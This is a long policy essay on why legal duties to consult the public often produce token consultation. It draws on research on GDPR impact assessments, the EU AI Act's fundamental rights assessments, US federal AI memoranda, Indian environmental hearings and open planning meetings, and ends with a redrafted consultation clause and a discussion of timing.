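These findings come from employment law, and judges may treat consultation differently, but there are reasons to expect something similar. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to infer an employer's intent. A judge deciding whether an official was ever open to persuasion must also infer a state of mind. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists three conditions that Edelman thought encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret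 the law for organisations. A duty to seek people's views "where appropriate" meets all three when a hired consultant carries it out and nobody measures its outcomes.

*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), another essay on the book, argues that turning law into management routines is not always harmful. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers among managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Employers had to answer to the government for the goals, but they could complete the training without changing whom they promoted.

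### Audits and privacy offices

Auditors can make the same mistake as judges. In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that the spread of auditing had led organisations to rearrange their work so that it was easy to audit, while auditors increasingly checked the records of control systems instead of the work. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) answered critics of that argument with a model of how audit trails shape organisations, and concluded that auditing does not have to undermine what an organisation values and may even add to it. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) looks back on both the argument and the model.

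The bus company's case shows how both views can be right. Its consultation report alone would have passed an audit, and only outside documents, such as the supplier's contract, showed that the consultation was empty. Companies have a reason to delay signing if they know that auditors will compare the dates of the contract and the consultation, but if auditors only count submissions, companies have a reason to collect them.

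*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied Edelman's theory to privacy. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and watched product demonstrations. Much of privacy law is vague, so the people who run compliance inside companies decide what it means in practice. They tend to treat the law as a source of risk to the company, from lawsuits and investigations, and lose sight of the risk to the person whose data the company holds. Where the rules are clear, they are often about process, and vendors sell software that produces the required paper trail. In an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove, Waldman said that technology companies are very good at "neutering process into check-box compliance", and listed impact assessments and privacy offices among the processes.

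Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect people. Interviews can't show how much worse privacy would be without their offices. But the account adds to the model by showing that the person choosing between token and substantive consultation is often someone whose job is to reduce legal risk. A token consultation that satisfies the regulator fully achieves that person's goal.

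European practitioners describe much the same thing. For *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (2023), Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten ran focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, and again in November 2019. Participants found official templates more useful for demonstrating compliance than for thinking about data protection. They also said companies might not take the British regulator's fines very seriously, because advisers had told them the fines would always be proportionate. One consultant thought Facebook would shrug off a fine of five billion but would have to respond to a ban on using people's data. This matches the model's distinction between a sanction the company can afford and one that stops the project.

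### What guidance asks for and what companies do

The best evidence on AI companies comes from Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International but no private companies, to find out why the documents recommend involving outsiders. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them at length.

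Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted participation to shift some power over decisions towards the people affected. The same number wanted it to help developers better understand the setting in which people would use the system, and 22 wanted it to reveal risks. When asked why they involved outsiders or colleagues, 58% of the practitioners chose understanding their needs and 48% chose making the product easier to use, but only 11% chose giving agency to the people affected. Legal requirements were a reason for 28%, who ranked them as very important.

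The survey mostly shows what companies do when the law requires little of them, because it was not about any particular consultation duty. The model predicts that they will then consult only people whose information is worth more than it costs. This is close to what Kallina and colleagues found. Typical end users took part in developing 58% of the systems, affected people who don't use the system took part in 11%, and the general public in 4%. The percentages in the paper imply that 37 respondents expected their system to affect the general public, and that only three of them had involved the public.

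Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It is safer to conclude that hardly any developers consult the public, whether or not they expect their system to affect it.

According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), large American corporations took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s because it improved products and saved time and money. Participation did not have to benefit the employees who took part, and was very unlikely to give them any power.

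The ten interviews help explain the €500,000 in the model. Eight interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests. None described working out the system's purpose with its users or anyone else it would affect. Management or a client usually set the purpose, and outsiders arrived once there was a prototype to try. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and managers replied only that they would "do a bit" if bad press began to affect the company's numbers.

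The model leaves out a risk that seven interviewees mentioned: outsiders' views might contradict what managers or colleagues personally believed. One said, "People are managing egos and careers." A change can hurt the manager who championed the original plan even if it costs the company nothing.

The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the sample probably leans towards people who favour it, and ordinary practice may be worse. But almost half of the respondents had technical roles, and some may not have known about consultations that other departments ran. The 4% may therefore undercount consultations, though a consultation that the engineers never heard about is unlikely to have changed much.

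In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", or presenting a project as participatory when the people involved have little power or are being exploited. The term covers token consultation, but also cases where a company uses what people contribute and gives them nothing for it, such as when web users label images for free to prove they are not robots. Sloane and colleagues also describe cities that require participation workshops before they grant a permit. These workshops can become performances in which experts do not take the participants' needs into account.

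They add that a company may consult people while it is developing a product, but then expects to sell the product in new places at little extra cost. This gives a software company a stronger financial reason to do the minimum than a mining company has. If the bus company's supplier sold the same cameras in 30 cities, substantive consultations in all 30 would cost €6 million, not counting any changes to the product, while token consultations would cost €600,000.

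### Other explanations

Poor consultation may have causes other than incentives. Duty holders often say that they don't know how to consult, that people don't want to take part, or that what people say is of little use.

The complaint about guidance is partly right. The privacy professionals in the focus groups agreed that developers should ask people about their expectations early, but said they lacked practical ways to do it. Many were not trained risk assessors, and one said of the available guidance, "There's no one document that you can go and say I'll use this". Better guidance could make consultation cheaper and more informative. If it halved the €200,000 cost in the model and doubled the value of the information, the extra cost would fall to €380,000 and the threshold from 11.6 points to 7.6. The lower threshold would matter a good deal where a court might reject the consultation,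 but not where the worst outcome is a reprimand.

But lack of skill can't explain the whole pattern. Companies that rarely talk to the public are good at talking to customers, and 42% of the respondents surveyed by Kallina and colleagues had tested prototypes with outsiders. Kallina and colleagues also cite earlier interviews by Groves and colleagues with AI practitioners who favoured public participation. These practitioners knew the best practices in theory but rarely saw them used, and often blamed a lack of time and money.

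It is harder to judge whether people lack the time or interest to take part. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people indirectly connected to AI systems, including data workers, activists and developers. The obstacles they describe are mostly a lack of information, no real chance to refuse, and a lack of influence over the result. They also mention Reddit's volunteer moderators, who showed both time and interest when they closed some 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. But the researchers recruited through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, so their interviewees were unusually engaged, and the study is weak evidence about people who never join such groups.

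Low turnout may also result from token consultation. Suppose an evening meeting costs a passenger €40 in time and travel, and a better plan would save her €400 in wrongful fines. Going makes sense only if she has at least a one in ten chance of changing the plan. If the company has already signed the contract, she is right to stay at home, and the company can then report that passengers were not interested.

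The claim that people's input is of little use is sometimes correct. Passengers, for example, are unlikely to improve the camera's image compression. But duty holders who really believed this would have less reason to avoid consultation, because useless comments would not force expensive changes. If the €500,000 and the €100,000 in the model are both set to zero, the extra cost is only €180,000 and the threshold is 3.6 points. One of Kallina's interviewees gave a different reason for the reluctance, which was that "we're going to get answers we don't want". Such answers can be very useful to the people affected even if they are a nuisance to the company.

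Commercial pressure is also an incomplete explanation. The EU's own institutions are not businesses, yet only three of the 79 assessments in the EDPS survey documented any consultation. The model can still apply to public bodies, because they also have deadlines, budgets and officials with careers.

### Evidence that would separate them

Each explanation predicts that a different reform would work.

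| Explanation | Reform that should help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | A real chance that poor consultation stops the project | Duty holders who face that chance consult no better |
| Missing guidance and skill | Training and practical tools, with the same sanctions | Trained staff consult customers well but ignore other affected people |
| Participants lack time or interest | Payment and convenient meetings | Unpaid people turn up when the decision is open |
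| Input is of little use | Narrower questions, or exempting technical decisions | Independent experts find useful points that the duty holder ignored |

Kallina and colleagues' comparison of systems for regulated and unregulated industries is a rough test of the first row. Legal or compliance staff took part in 59% of the regulated group and 29% of the unregulated group, outside risk assessors in 17% and 2%, and the public in 3% and 5%. Companies in regulated industries seem to add the people who can help them satisfy a regulator, as Edelman and Waldman would expect. Affected non-users also took part more often in the regulated group, at 17% against 5%, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 15 groups. Regulated industries also differ from others in many ways besides the law.

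A regulator could run a much better test by randomly assigning the next 200 projects that need a consultation to four groups of 50. Duty holders in the first group would get training, and those in the second would get money to pay participants. The regulator would warn those in the third in advance that it would suspend any project whose consultation came too late to change it. The fourth group would carry on as usual. A panel would judge how useful each point from the public was, without knowing the project's group or what the duty holder had decided. The regulator would then count how many of the useful points had changed a project.

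The employment research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests that training would not work as well as the threat of suspension. Diversity training did little to change who became a manager, while goals that employers had to answer for did change it. Lawmakers therefore probably can't rely on guidance alone.

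## Writing the duty: triggers, exceptions and exemptions

A threat of suspension only works on those the duty covers. A company that can show the duty never applied to it avoids the expense of consulting and has no reason to fear a court. When the wording is weak, counts of breaches also miss the problem, because a body that consults nobody breaks no rule if consultation was optional.

The main duties differ most in the two columns on the right.

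| Rule | Who must consult | Whom | When | Main way out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental law (NEPA), since 2025 | Federal agencies | The public | On announcing a full statement; on the draft, often only if the agency chooses | Classing a project as minor | Courts |
| India's EIA rules of 2006 | Developers | Local people, at a hearing | After the draft assessment | Size limits, waivers for some expansions | Expert committee and government |
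| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | People whose data they will use, or their representatives | Before the use begins | "Where appropriate"; commercial or public interests; security | The organisation, unless a regulator looks |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 and Recital 96 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some banks and insurers | Affected groups, experts and campaigners, who "could" take part | Before first use | No obligation to consult them | Market surveillance authority, which receives the results |
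| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal departments | Lawyers; from level II, outside experts, unless the department publishes the specifications | Before launch | No obligation to consult affected people | The department; the Treasury Board at level IV |
| US memorandum M-24-10 (2024) | Federal agencies | Affected communities and the public | Design, development and use | Waiver from the agency's own AI chief | The agency, which reports to the White House budget office |
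| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | End users and the public | Development and use | Waiver from the agency's own AI chief | The agency, which reports to the White House budget office |

The Indian rules are well drafted in this respect because they require one party to hear local people and give the decision to another. Yet Indian hearings had no detectable effect on the environment, so good wording is not enough, though without it a court or regulator has little to enforce.

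### Article 35(9), phrase by phrase

The GDPR's one-sentence consultation clause begins "Where appropriate", and the UK kept that wording after leaving the EU (*Data protection impact assessment*). The organisation that wants to use the data decides whether consultation is appropriate, and needs no one's agreement. *Where are the Missing Data Subjects?* (2021), a policy brief from the Brussels research group SMIT, points out that the regulation gives no examples of when consultation would be appropriate. It adds that organisations have little interest in deciding that it is, because consulting makes the assessment more work.

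The next words, "shall seek the views", are mandatory, but they apply only once the organisation has decided that the duty exists. They also require it only to seek views, so sending out a survey and deleting the replies would meet that wording.

The clause then names "data subjects or their representatives". Data subjects are the people whose data the organisation will use, so the clause leaves out anyone who is affected but does not appear in the data. If a police force feeds ten years of crime reports into software that decides where to send patrols, a teenager who moved to the area last month is not in the reports, but the police will stop him more often. The word "or" also lets the organisation choose between asking people directly and asking a body that speaks for them. That is sensible when the people are hard to reach, but it also lets the organisation pick the friendlier of the two.

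The consultation must seek views "on the intended processing", which at least places it before the data use starts. It can still come after the contract, so the bus company would not have breached this requirement by signing first.

The duty ends with an exception: the organisation must seek views "without prejudice to the protection of commercial or public interests" or the security of its operations. This could mean that the organisation can black out a trade secret and consult on the rest, or that it can skip the consultation altogether. SMIT warns that an organisation can use the exception to skip consultation even where redaction would have solved the problem. On the broadest reading, commercial interests include the money that the bus company could lose if passengers raise a good point. A regulator would probably reject that argument, but might never be asked to consider it.

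The same article contains a firmer duty. Article 35(2) says the organisation "shall seek the advice" of its data protection officer, if it has one, with no "where appropriate" and no list of protected interests. In the EDPS survey, EU institutions documented the officer's input far more often than the views of the people concerned. The difference in wording probably explains some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the officer is in-house and can be consulted at no extra cost.

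European regulators could have published a list of criteria for "where appropriate", though there is a reasonable case for vague wording. The GDPR covers hospitals, dating apps and village football clubs, and no legislator could list in advance every situation in which consultation makes sense. An insurer building a fraud-detection system, for example, can't reasonably consult fraudsters. Regulators faced the same difficulty with "high risk", the term that decides whether an organisation has to make an assessment at all. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they published nine criteria for it, including scoring people, systematic monitoring, sensitive data and vulnerable people such as children or employees. Processing that meets two of the nine will in most cases need an assessment.

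In the same guidelines of October 2017, regulators did say that an organisation should document its reasons if it decides not to seek people's views, or if its final decision goes against those views. The EDPS survey suggests that few institutions took much notice.

### The new European form

A standard form may work better than a guideline because an empty box is easy to see. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft form for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) on 10 March 2026. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has separate boxes for the data protection officer and the people concerned.

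| | Data protection officer | People whose data it is |
|---|---|---|
| Record their opinion | Yes, if there is an officer | "Where appropriate" |
| Explain why they did not take part | No | Yes |
| Explain what the organisation did with their advice | Yes | No |

The second row is an improvement. If the institutions in the EDPS survey had used this form, each one that consulted nobody would have had to write down why. A regulator could then have read the reasons in an afternoon and called the institutions whose reasons made no sense.

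The third row lets an organisation summarise what people told it and describe the workshop where they said it, without mentioning whether anything changed. This is a missed opportunity, because the 2017 guidelines already call for reasons where the decision departs from people's views, and the EDPB could have copied that line. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which accompanies the form, lists advice from the people concerned among the possible grounds for abandoning a project. But at the end of the form the organisation only has to tick a box for its decision. Explaining the decision and publishing the assessment are both optional.

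Organisations also don't have to use the form, as Liebermann (2026) notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation*. The comment period ran until 9 June 2026, and according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the EDPB then began reviewing the submissions before adopting a final version. After that, the EDPB (2026) says, all the data protection authorities will start adopting it as their own form or making their national forms compatible with it. So there is a fair chance that it becomes the normal way to write a DPIA in Europe, and that organisations explain not consulting with a stock sentence like the one in India's mining minutes. They could fill the box with "Consultation was not considered appropriate given the nature of the processing".

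In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. It would amend the GDPR to provide for a common form and to replace the national lists of high-risk processing with a single European one. The proposal does not change Article 35(9), so the words "where appropriate" would stay.

### From "shall" to "could" in the AI Act

The EU had a chance to write a firmer clause when it drafted the AI Act, which requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 (National Law Review, *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, 2023) included a paragraph on participation. The organisation using the system "shall" involve representatives of the people it was likely to affect, and had to give them six weeks to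 respond (quoted in Mantelero, 2024, which traces the drafting history).

Parliament's version also had gaps. It exempted small and medium-sized firms and required other organisations to involve people only to the best extent possible. The bodies it named as examples were mostly institutions, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, which know the law but may never have met the tenants or patients affected. However, a court could have checked whether the required six weeks had passed.

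None of this survived in the binding part of the Act. Article 27 requires the organisation to describe the groups its system may affect and the harm it may do them, but not to speak to them. The text on participation moved to Recital 96, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the law | Binding article | Recital |
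| Verb | "Shall" involve | "Could involve" |
| Condition | To the best extent possible | "Where appropriate" |
| Time to respond | Six weeks | None given |
| Small and medium-sized firms | Exempt | Free to choose, like everyone else |

Recital 96 adds independent experts and civil society organisations to those who could be consulted, and suggests they could help design the remedies. But organisations were already free to invite them, and this sentence in the recital does not change any organisation's obligations under the Act.

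The trigger is narrow too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the assessment is required only of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of a few listed systems, such as those for credit scoring and insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but doesn't have to make the assessment, so it has no occasion to consider whom it could involve.

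The duty also starts late. The rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but more than 110 companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on the rules, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says the delay helped speed through a separate Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations now have to comply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

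The Commission's draft questionnaire for these assessments is open for comment until 15 January 2027, which is probably the last easy chance to restore participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, called stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, described DPIAs as often minimal, with no public participation, and wanted clear standards so that the new assessments would not have the same problems. But the Commission says the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which has no item on consultation. It has also invited organisations that will use high-risk systems to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems. It could also ask some of the people affected by those systems to read the results.

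A questionnaire can't create a duty that the Act lacks, but it could make an organisation that consulted nobody explain why, as the EDPB's form does.

### Duties on government departments

On Canada's questionnaire, departments report whether they have consulted people inside and outside government. The directive behind it doesn't require them to speak to any claimants, so a department that answers no loses only a few points.

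In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for US federal AI that affects people's rights. One required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and to use their feedback in decisions about the system. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, under a new president, the same office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which still has a minimum practice on consultation. In its heading, however, "end users and the public" replaces "affected communities and the public".

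Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags claims as suspicious. The end users are the caseworkers who see the flags. The agency can test the screens with 20 caseworkers, fix the font size, and report that it consulted end users. A claimant whose payments stop is a member of the public, so the agency may consult her too, but the heading doesn't specifically mention people affected by the software. Kallina and colleagues found that developers already involve end users far more often than affected people who don't use the system. The 2025 wording therefore calls mostly for consultation that benefits agencies enough for them to hold it without a rule, whereas the 2024 wording called for the kind they were least likely to hold otherwise.

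The old duty was in force for only about four months after its deadline, which is too short to tell whether agencies would have followed it. It also gave an agency's own chief AI officer broad power to waive minimum practices, and the new memorandum keeps that power. That officer is usually also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI.

### Staying below the threshold

Numerical thresholds avoid the vagueness of "where appropriate" because anyone can check whether a mine exceeds a given size, but companies can plan around them. Under India's 2006 rules, mining leases below five hectares needed no environmental clearance. After the rules were introduced, companies took out more leases below that size and fewer just above it.

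A mine below five hectares was exempt from the whole process, including the study and the expert committee, and these companies were probably avoiding those requirements more than the hearing. At the 25-hectare line, which before 2006 determined only whether a hearing was required, Pande and Sudarshan saw much less sign of companies adjusting the size of their mines. This fits the cost model, in which a token hearing is so small a burden that it is hardly worth redesigning a mine to avoid one. A demanding consultation would be worth avoiding, so a legislator who strengthens the duty should expect more companies to keep their projects just below the threshold.

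The usual remedy is to add related projects together. Suppose a company wants to dig up 14.7 hectares and applies for three leases of 4.9 hectares each. If the rule counts all leases the same owner has taken within a kilometre in the past five years, the second application brings the total to 9.8 hectares and triggers the duty. The company's owner can still register each lease in a different relative's name, so the rule also has to count leases that the same person controls under other names.

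A software project is easier than a mine to split into parts that each fall below a consultation threshold. A city could buy one system as four modules, or call a permanent rollout a pilot and renew it every six months. Some thresholds also depend on figures the duty holder supplies, like the risk score in Canada. A threshold based on something an outsider can count, such as the number of people the system will score in a year, is harder to evade.

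Other projects escape the duty to consult because of their type. *Locating the Public in Indian Environmental Decision-making* (Kapoor and Dinesh, 2023) describes wind farms in Gujarat that were built without prior consultation. The villagers afterwards used a district complaints procedure to get back access to common land. In Jharkhand, two coal mines expanded without a public hearing, and Kapoor and Dinesh report hardship and danger to life for people living beside them. An exemption for expansions excludes the neighbours, who know best whether the company kept its earlier promises, though it can look reasonable because the mine is already there.

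### Changing the rules without asking

A government can also weaken the duty itself. Indian rules require the government to publish a draft of any change to environmental regulations and leave it open to public scrutiny for 60 days. The government may skip this step if it considers doing so to be in the "public interest". Kapoor and Dinesh found that between 2006 and 2020 it used this exception for 35 of 50 amendments to the environmental impact assessment rules.

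Some of the 35 amendments may have only corrected misprints, and the count doesn't separate those from the amendments that mattered. But an exception that covers 70% of cases has become the normal procedure. The exception has the same flaw as "where appropriate", because the body that would have to consult decides whether the public interest excuses it. Kapoor and Dinesh propose that a committee including people from outside government should define "public interest". A time limit might work better. If an amendment made without notice lapsed after, say, 120 days unless the government had consulted on it, the government could still act quickly in real emergencies but would gain very little by using the exception to avoid consultation.

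The United States has recently gone further by making some consultation optional. From 1978, rules from the White House Council on Environmental Quality required every federal agency to invite public comment on its draft environmental impact statements. The Council announced in February 2025 that it was rescinding those rules, and finalized the decision in January 2026. Agencies wrote their own procedures in the meantime. Under these, several agencies, including the Interior and Energy departments, no longer have to publish a draft for comment, though they still may.

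NEPA still requires one opportunity for public comment. Since 2023, an agency that announces a full impact statement has had to request comments on alternatives and likely effects at the scoping stage, while residents can still suggest a railway instead of a road. Residents have lost the right to read the analysis before the decision and point out, for example, that it has the wrong flood level for their bridge. An agency that keeps the draft stage voluntarily will tend to keep it for projects where it expects little trouble.

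In July 2025, the Interior and Energy departments published new procedures that took effect the same day. They invited comments at the same time, so anyone who objected was commenting on rules already in force.

### A weak clause rewritten

Suppose the bus company's city had written its consultation duty in the European style:

> Where appropriate, an operator shall seek the views of users on a proposed automated system, without prejudice to its commercial interests.

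A stronger version is longer, because it has to settle in advance the questions that the first one leaves to the company.

> 1. An operator must consult before it buys or commits to an automated system that meets two or more of the criteria in the annex.
> 2. It must consult the people the system could watch, score or penalise, whether or not they use its services, and groups that represent them.
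> 3. If it buys or extends several systems for the same purpose within three years, it must treat them as one system.
> 4. It may skip the consultation only if the regulator agrees beforehand, in writing, that consulting would endanger someone or defeat an investigation. It may black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes.
> 5. If it decides that this duty does not apply to a system, it must publish the decision and its reasons 30 days before it signs.
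> 6. The city may weaken this duty only after 60 days of public consultation. In an emergency it may suspend the duty once, for up to 90 days.

The first paragraph replaces "where appropriate" with a list. The annex could borrow the nine criteria that European regulators use. Cameras that film every passenger and send out fines meet at least three of them, since they monitor people systematically, work on a large scale and make automated decisions with legal effects. The company could still dispute a borderline case, but only on the facts. The words "commits itself to" would have covered the contract the company signed before publishing its draft.

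The new wording replaces "users" with everyone the system could watch, score or penalise. The cameras on a bus may also film people waiting at the stop and the drivers, who will have to deal with the angry passengers. Paragraph 3 stops the company from fitting 40 buses at a time and calling each batch a trial.

The fourth paragraph moves the decision on the exception from the company to the regulator. It also allows a document to be withheld without cancelling the consultation, so the supplier's source code can stay secret while passengers discuss how long the company should keep their pictures.

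Paragraph 5 may be the most useful of the six. It produces a public list of the systems on which nobody consulted, which researchers lack when they try to measure how often consultation is absent. It also lets a passengers' group object before the contract exists. The last paragraph responds to what happened in India and the United States. A later council could still repeal it, but would have to do so openly.

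The stronger clause has two drawbacks. It will sometimes require consultation on a system that nobody cares about, which gets companies used to treating consultation as a formality. The regulator will also need staff to answer requests for exceptions, and companies will have good reason to complain if each answer takes six months. The city could reduce both problems by starting with a short annex, reviewing the decisions published under paragraph 5 for two years, and then adding the kinds of system the annex left out.

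## Choosing when to consult and whom to hear

The stronger clause requires the bus company to consult before it buys or commits to a system. The company still has to decide how early to consult and how to choose whom to hear, and getting either wrong can make the consultation useless.

### How options close

A project loses options as it advances. The ticket cameras would lose them roughly like this:

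| Stage | What the company settles | What passengers can no longer change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wants to reduce unpaid travel | Whether to spend the money on something else, such as card readers that work |
| Supplier | It picks a firm that sells cameras | Whether to use cameras or more inspectors |
| Design | The software flags people and a fine follows | Who checks the flag, and how long the company keeps images |
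| Contract | 400 buses, with no right to cancel | The number of buses, or a trial on one route |
| Launch | The cameras start filming | The first wrongful fines |

For a mine or a road, the choice of site takes the place of the choice of supplier. The order of these decisions also varies. The bus company, for example, signed its contract before deciding how the fines would work, so passengers could still get an inspector added.

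Options usually become harder to choose before they disappear. Suppose the contract had let the company cancel for €1 million, and that hiring more inspectors would have been worth €300,000 more to it than the cameras. The inspectors are the better choice by €300,000 in December, before the company signs, but the worse choice by €700,000 in February, only because of the cancellation fee. A passenger who argues for inspectors in February has to show that they are better by more than €1 million. Changing course could also embarrass a mayor who has already promised the cameras on television.

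In India, companies usually consult after most of these stages. Down To Earth's *Environment Impact Assessment*, an article in an Indian environmental magazine, explains that the public gets one chance to comment, after the draft report, when the company has already chosen the site and the technology. In Sweden, a developer must consult the public before applying for permission and include a record of the consultation in its application. The developer of a facility for spent nuclear fuel held several rounds of meetings and took some of the people concerned on a two-day trip to a similar plant.

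Ghana consults throughout the assessment and after approval. When local people objected to a petrol station near a sacred pond, the environmental agency told the developer to change the layout and install more expensive tanks to protect the water. Down To Earth advocates reform in India and takes its foreign examples from a 2021 webinar, so these examples are better evidence of what other countries' rules require than of how well the rules usually work.

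In Malaysia, the federal or state government approves a project before the developer begins the environmental impact assessment (EIA), according to *How Public Input Affects EIA Reports*, an investigation by the environmental news site Macaranga. The Department of Environment then judges only whether the EIA report is technically sound. In 2021 the rare earth company Lynas wanted to build a disposal site for radioactive waste, and its report drew 4,000 comments, about 40 times the average. Most opposed the site, but the department approved the report. An official explained that people who don't want a project "have to tell the approving authority", but that authority has already approved the project by the time the public can comment on the report.

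Public bodies can also buy software before they ask anyone about it. In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a group of residents how it should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a local radio reporter who attended, describes the residents' surprise at how many AI tools the county already had. These included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates, and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One resident asked why the group was there if the county was already using all this. This is only one county, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

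### A test for the day of the hearing

Anyone can judge the timing of a consultation by asking which alternatives the duty holder could still choose on the day of the hearing. This means listing the alternatives, including dropping the project and reaching the same goal some other way, and finding out who could choose each one that day and how difficult or expensive switching to it would be. Contracts, permits, budgets and public promises are better evidence than the duty holder's assurance that it has an open mind.

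In the Malaysian process, the department holding the consultation couldn't cancel the waste site, and the government that could cancel it wasn't holding the consultation. The design could still change, and Macaranga found that such changes do happen. Consultants must talk to local communities before writing the larger reports, and after doing so, one proposed widening a river to prevent floods and another proposed a wall against noise. Consultation can therefore be substantive on matters such as noise even when it is token on whether the project should exist.

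In Snohomish, the residents came too late to decide whether the county should buy Cora. They could still influence the rules for using it and the next contracts. In principle, the county could also stop using a tool, though probably at some cost.

A good time to consult is when the duty holder has worked out two or three alternatives but hasn't chosen one. Consulting earlier isn't always better, because people can't say much about a plan that doesn't exist yet. If the bus company had asked passengers for their views on "innovation in ticketing", nobody would have mentioned travel passes that fail on the card reader. A second round on the detailed design is worth paying for if the details can hurt people, as the automatic fines could.

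### Open meetings

There are four common ways to decide whom to hear, and each misses different people.

| Method | Whom it tends to miss | Cost to the duty holder |
|---|---|---|
| Open meeting | Busy people, and people who each have only a little at stake | Low: a hall, a notice and staff time |
| Invited organisations | People with no organisation, or who disagree with theirs | Low, because the organisations do much of the work |
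| Elected or recognised representatives | People who can't vote for them, and minorities within the group | Low, because they already have offices and staff |
| Selection by lot | Small groups, and people who decline the invitation | High: letters, payments, facilitators and several days |

The best evidence on open meetings comes from American local government. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017. It identified 3,123 people who spoke at hearings on projects with more than one unit of housing, and matched 83% of them to the voter register. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) studied city council meetings in 115 Californian cities in a similar way, with more than 100,000 matched speakers.

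| | Massachusetts speakers | Massachusetts comparison | California speakers | California comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Homeowners | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| White, not Hispanic | Not measured | Not measured | 62% | 46% |

The researchers compared speakers with registered voters who did not speak, except on homeownership in Massachusetts. For that, they checked 85 speakers in one town, Arlington, against property records and compared them with the town's population.

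The commenters' opinions were more lopsided than their ages. In Massachusetts, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and fewer than 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, 56% of voters in these towns voted to keep a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning if they include affordable homes. Some people who spoke against a project may have voted for the law, since it is easier to support affordable housing in general than a building site next door. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported the proposed housing.

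Older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, so finding younger speakers on the same streets might not have changed much. Einstein and colleagues put more weight on incentives. Suppose, as an invented example, that a block of flats would cost each of 40 neighbours $2,000 in noise and lost parking, and save each of 1,000 future tenants $200 in rent. The tenants would gain $200,000 in total and the neighbours would lose $80,000. If going to the meeting takes $40 worth of time and has a 5% chance of changing the decision, a neighbour can expect to gain $100 by going and a tenant only $10, so the neighbours go and the tenants don't.

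The law makes this worse. Massachusetts towns must post notices and advertise hearings in a newspaper, but they send letters only to the applicant and to nearby landowners, whose names they take from the property tax list. A tenant next door isn't on that list, and the town can't write to people who haven't moved in yet.

Making meetings easier to attend seems to help less than hoped. Most of the Californian cities let people speak by phone or video during the pandemic, and many later stopped. Martin and Venugopal found that stopping reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change the mix of people who spoke, apart from some shift in their ages. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year, with or without a video link.

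Critics of consultation use results like these to argue that it lets opponents block new projects, but people can speak against a project without having the power to stop it. The speakers also raised useful points. One woman in Newburyport pointed out that her street already flooded and that nobody had assessed how the project would affect existing homes. A planning board can learn about such problems from an open meeting, but it shouldn't treat the meeting as a poll of the town.

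### What people raise at the hearing

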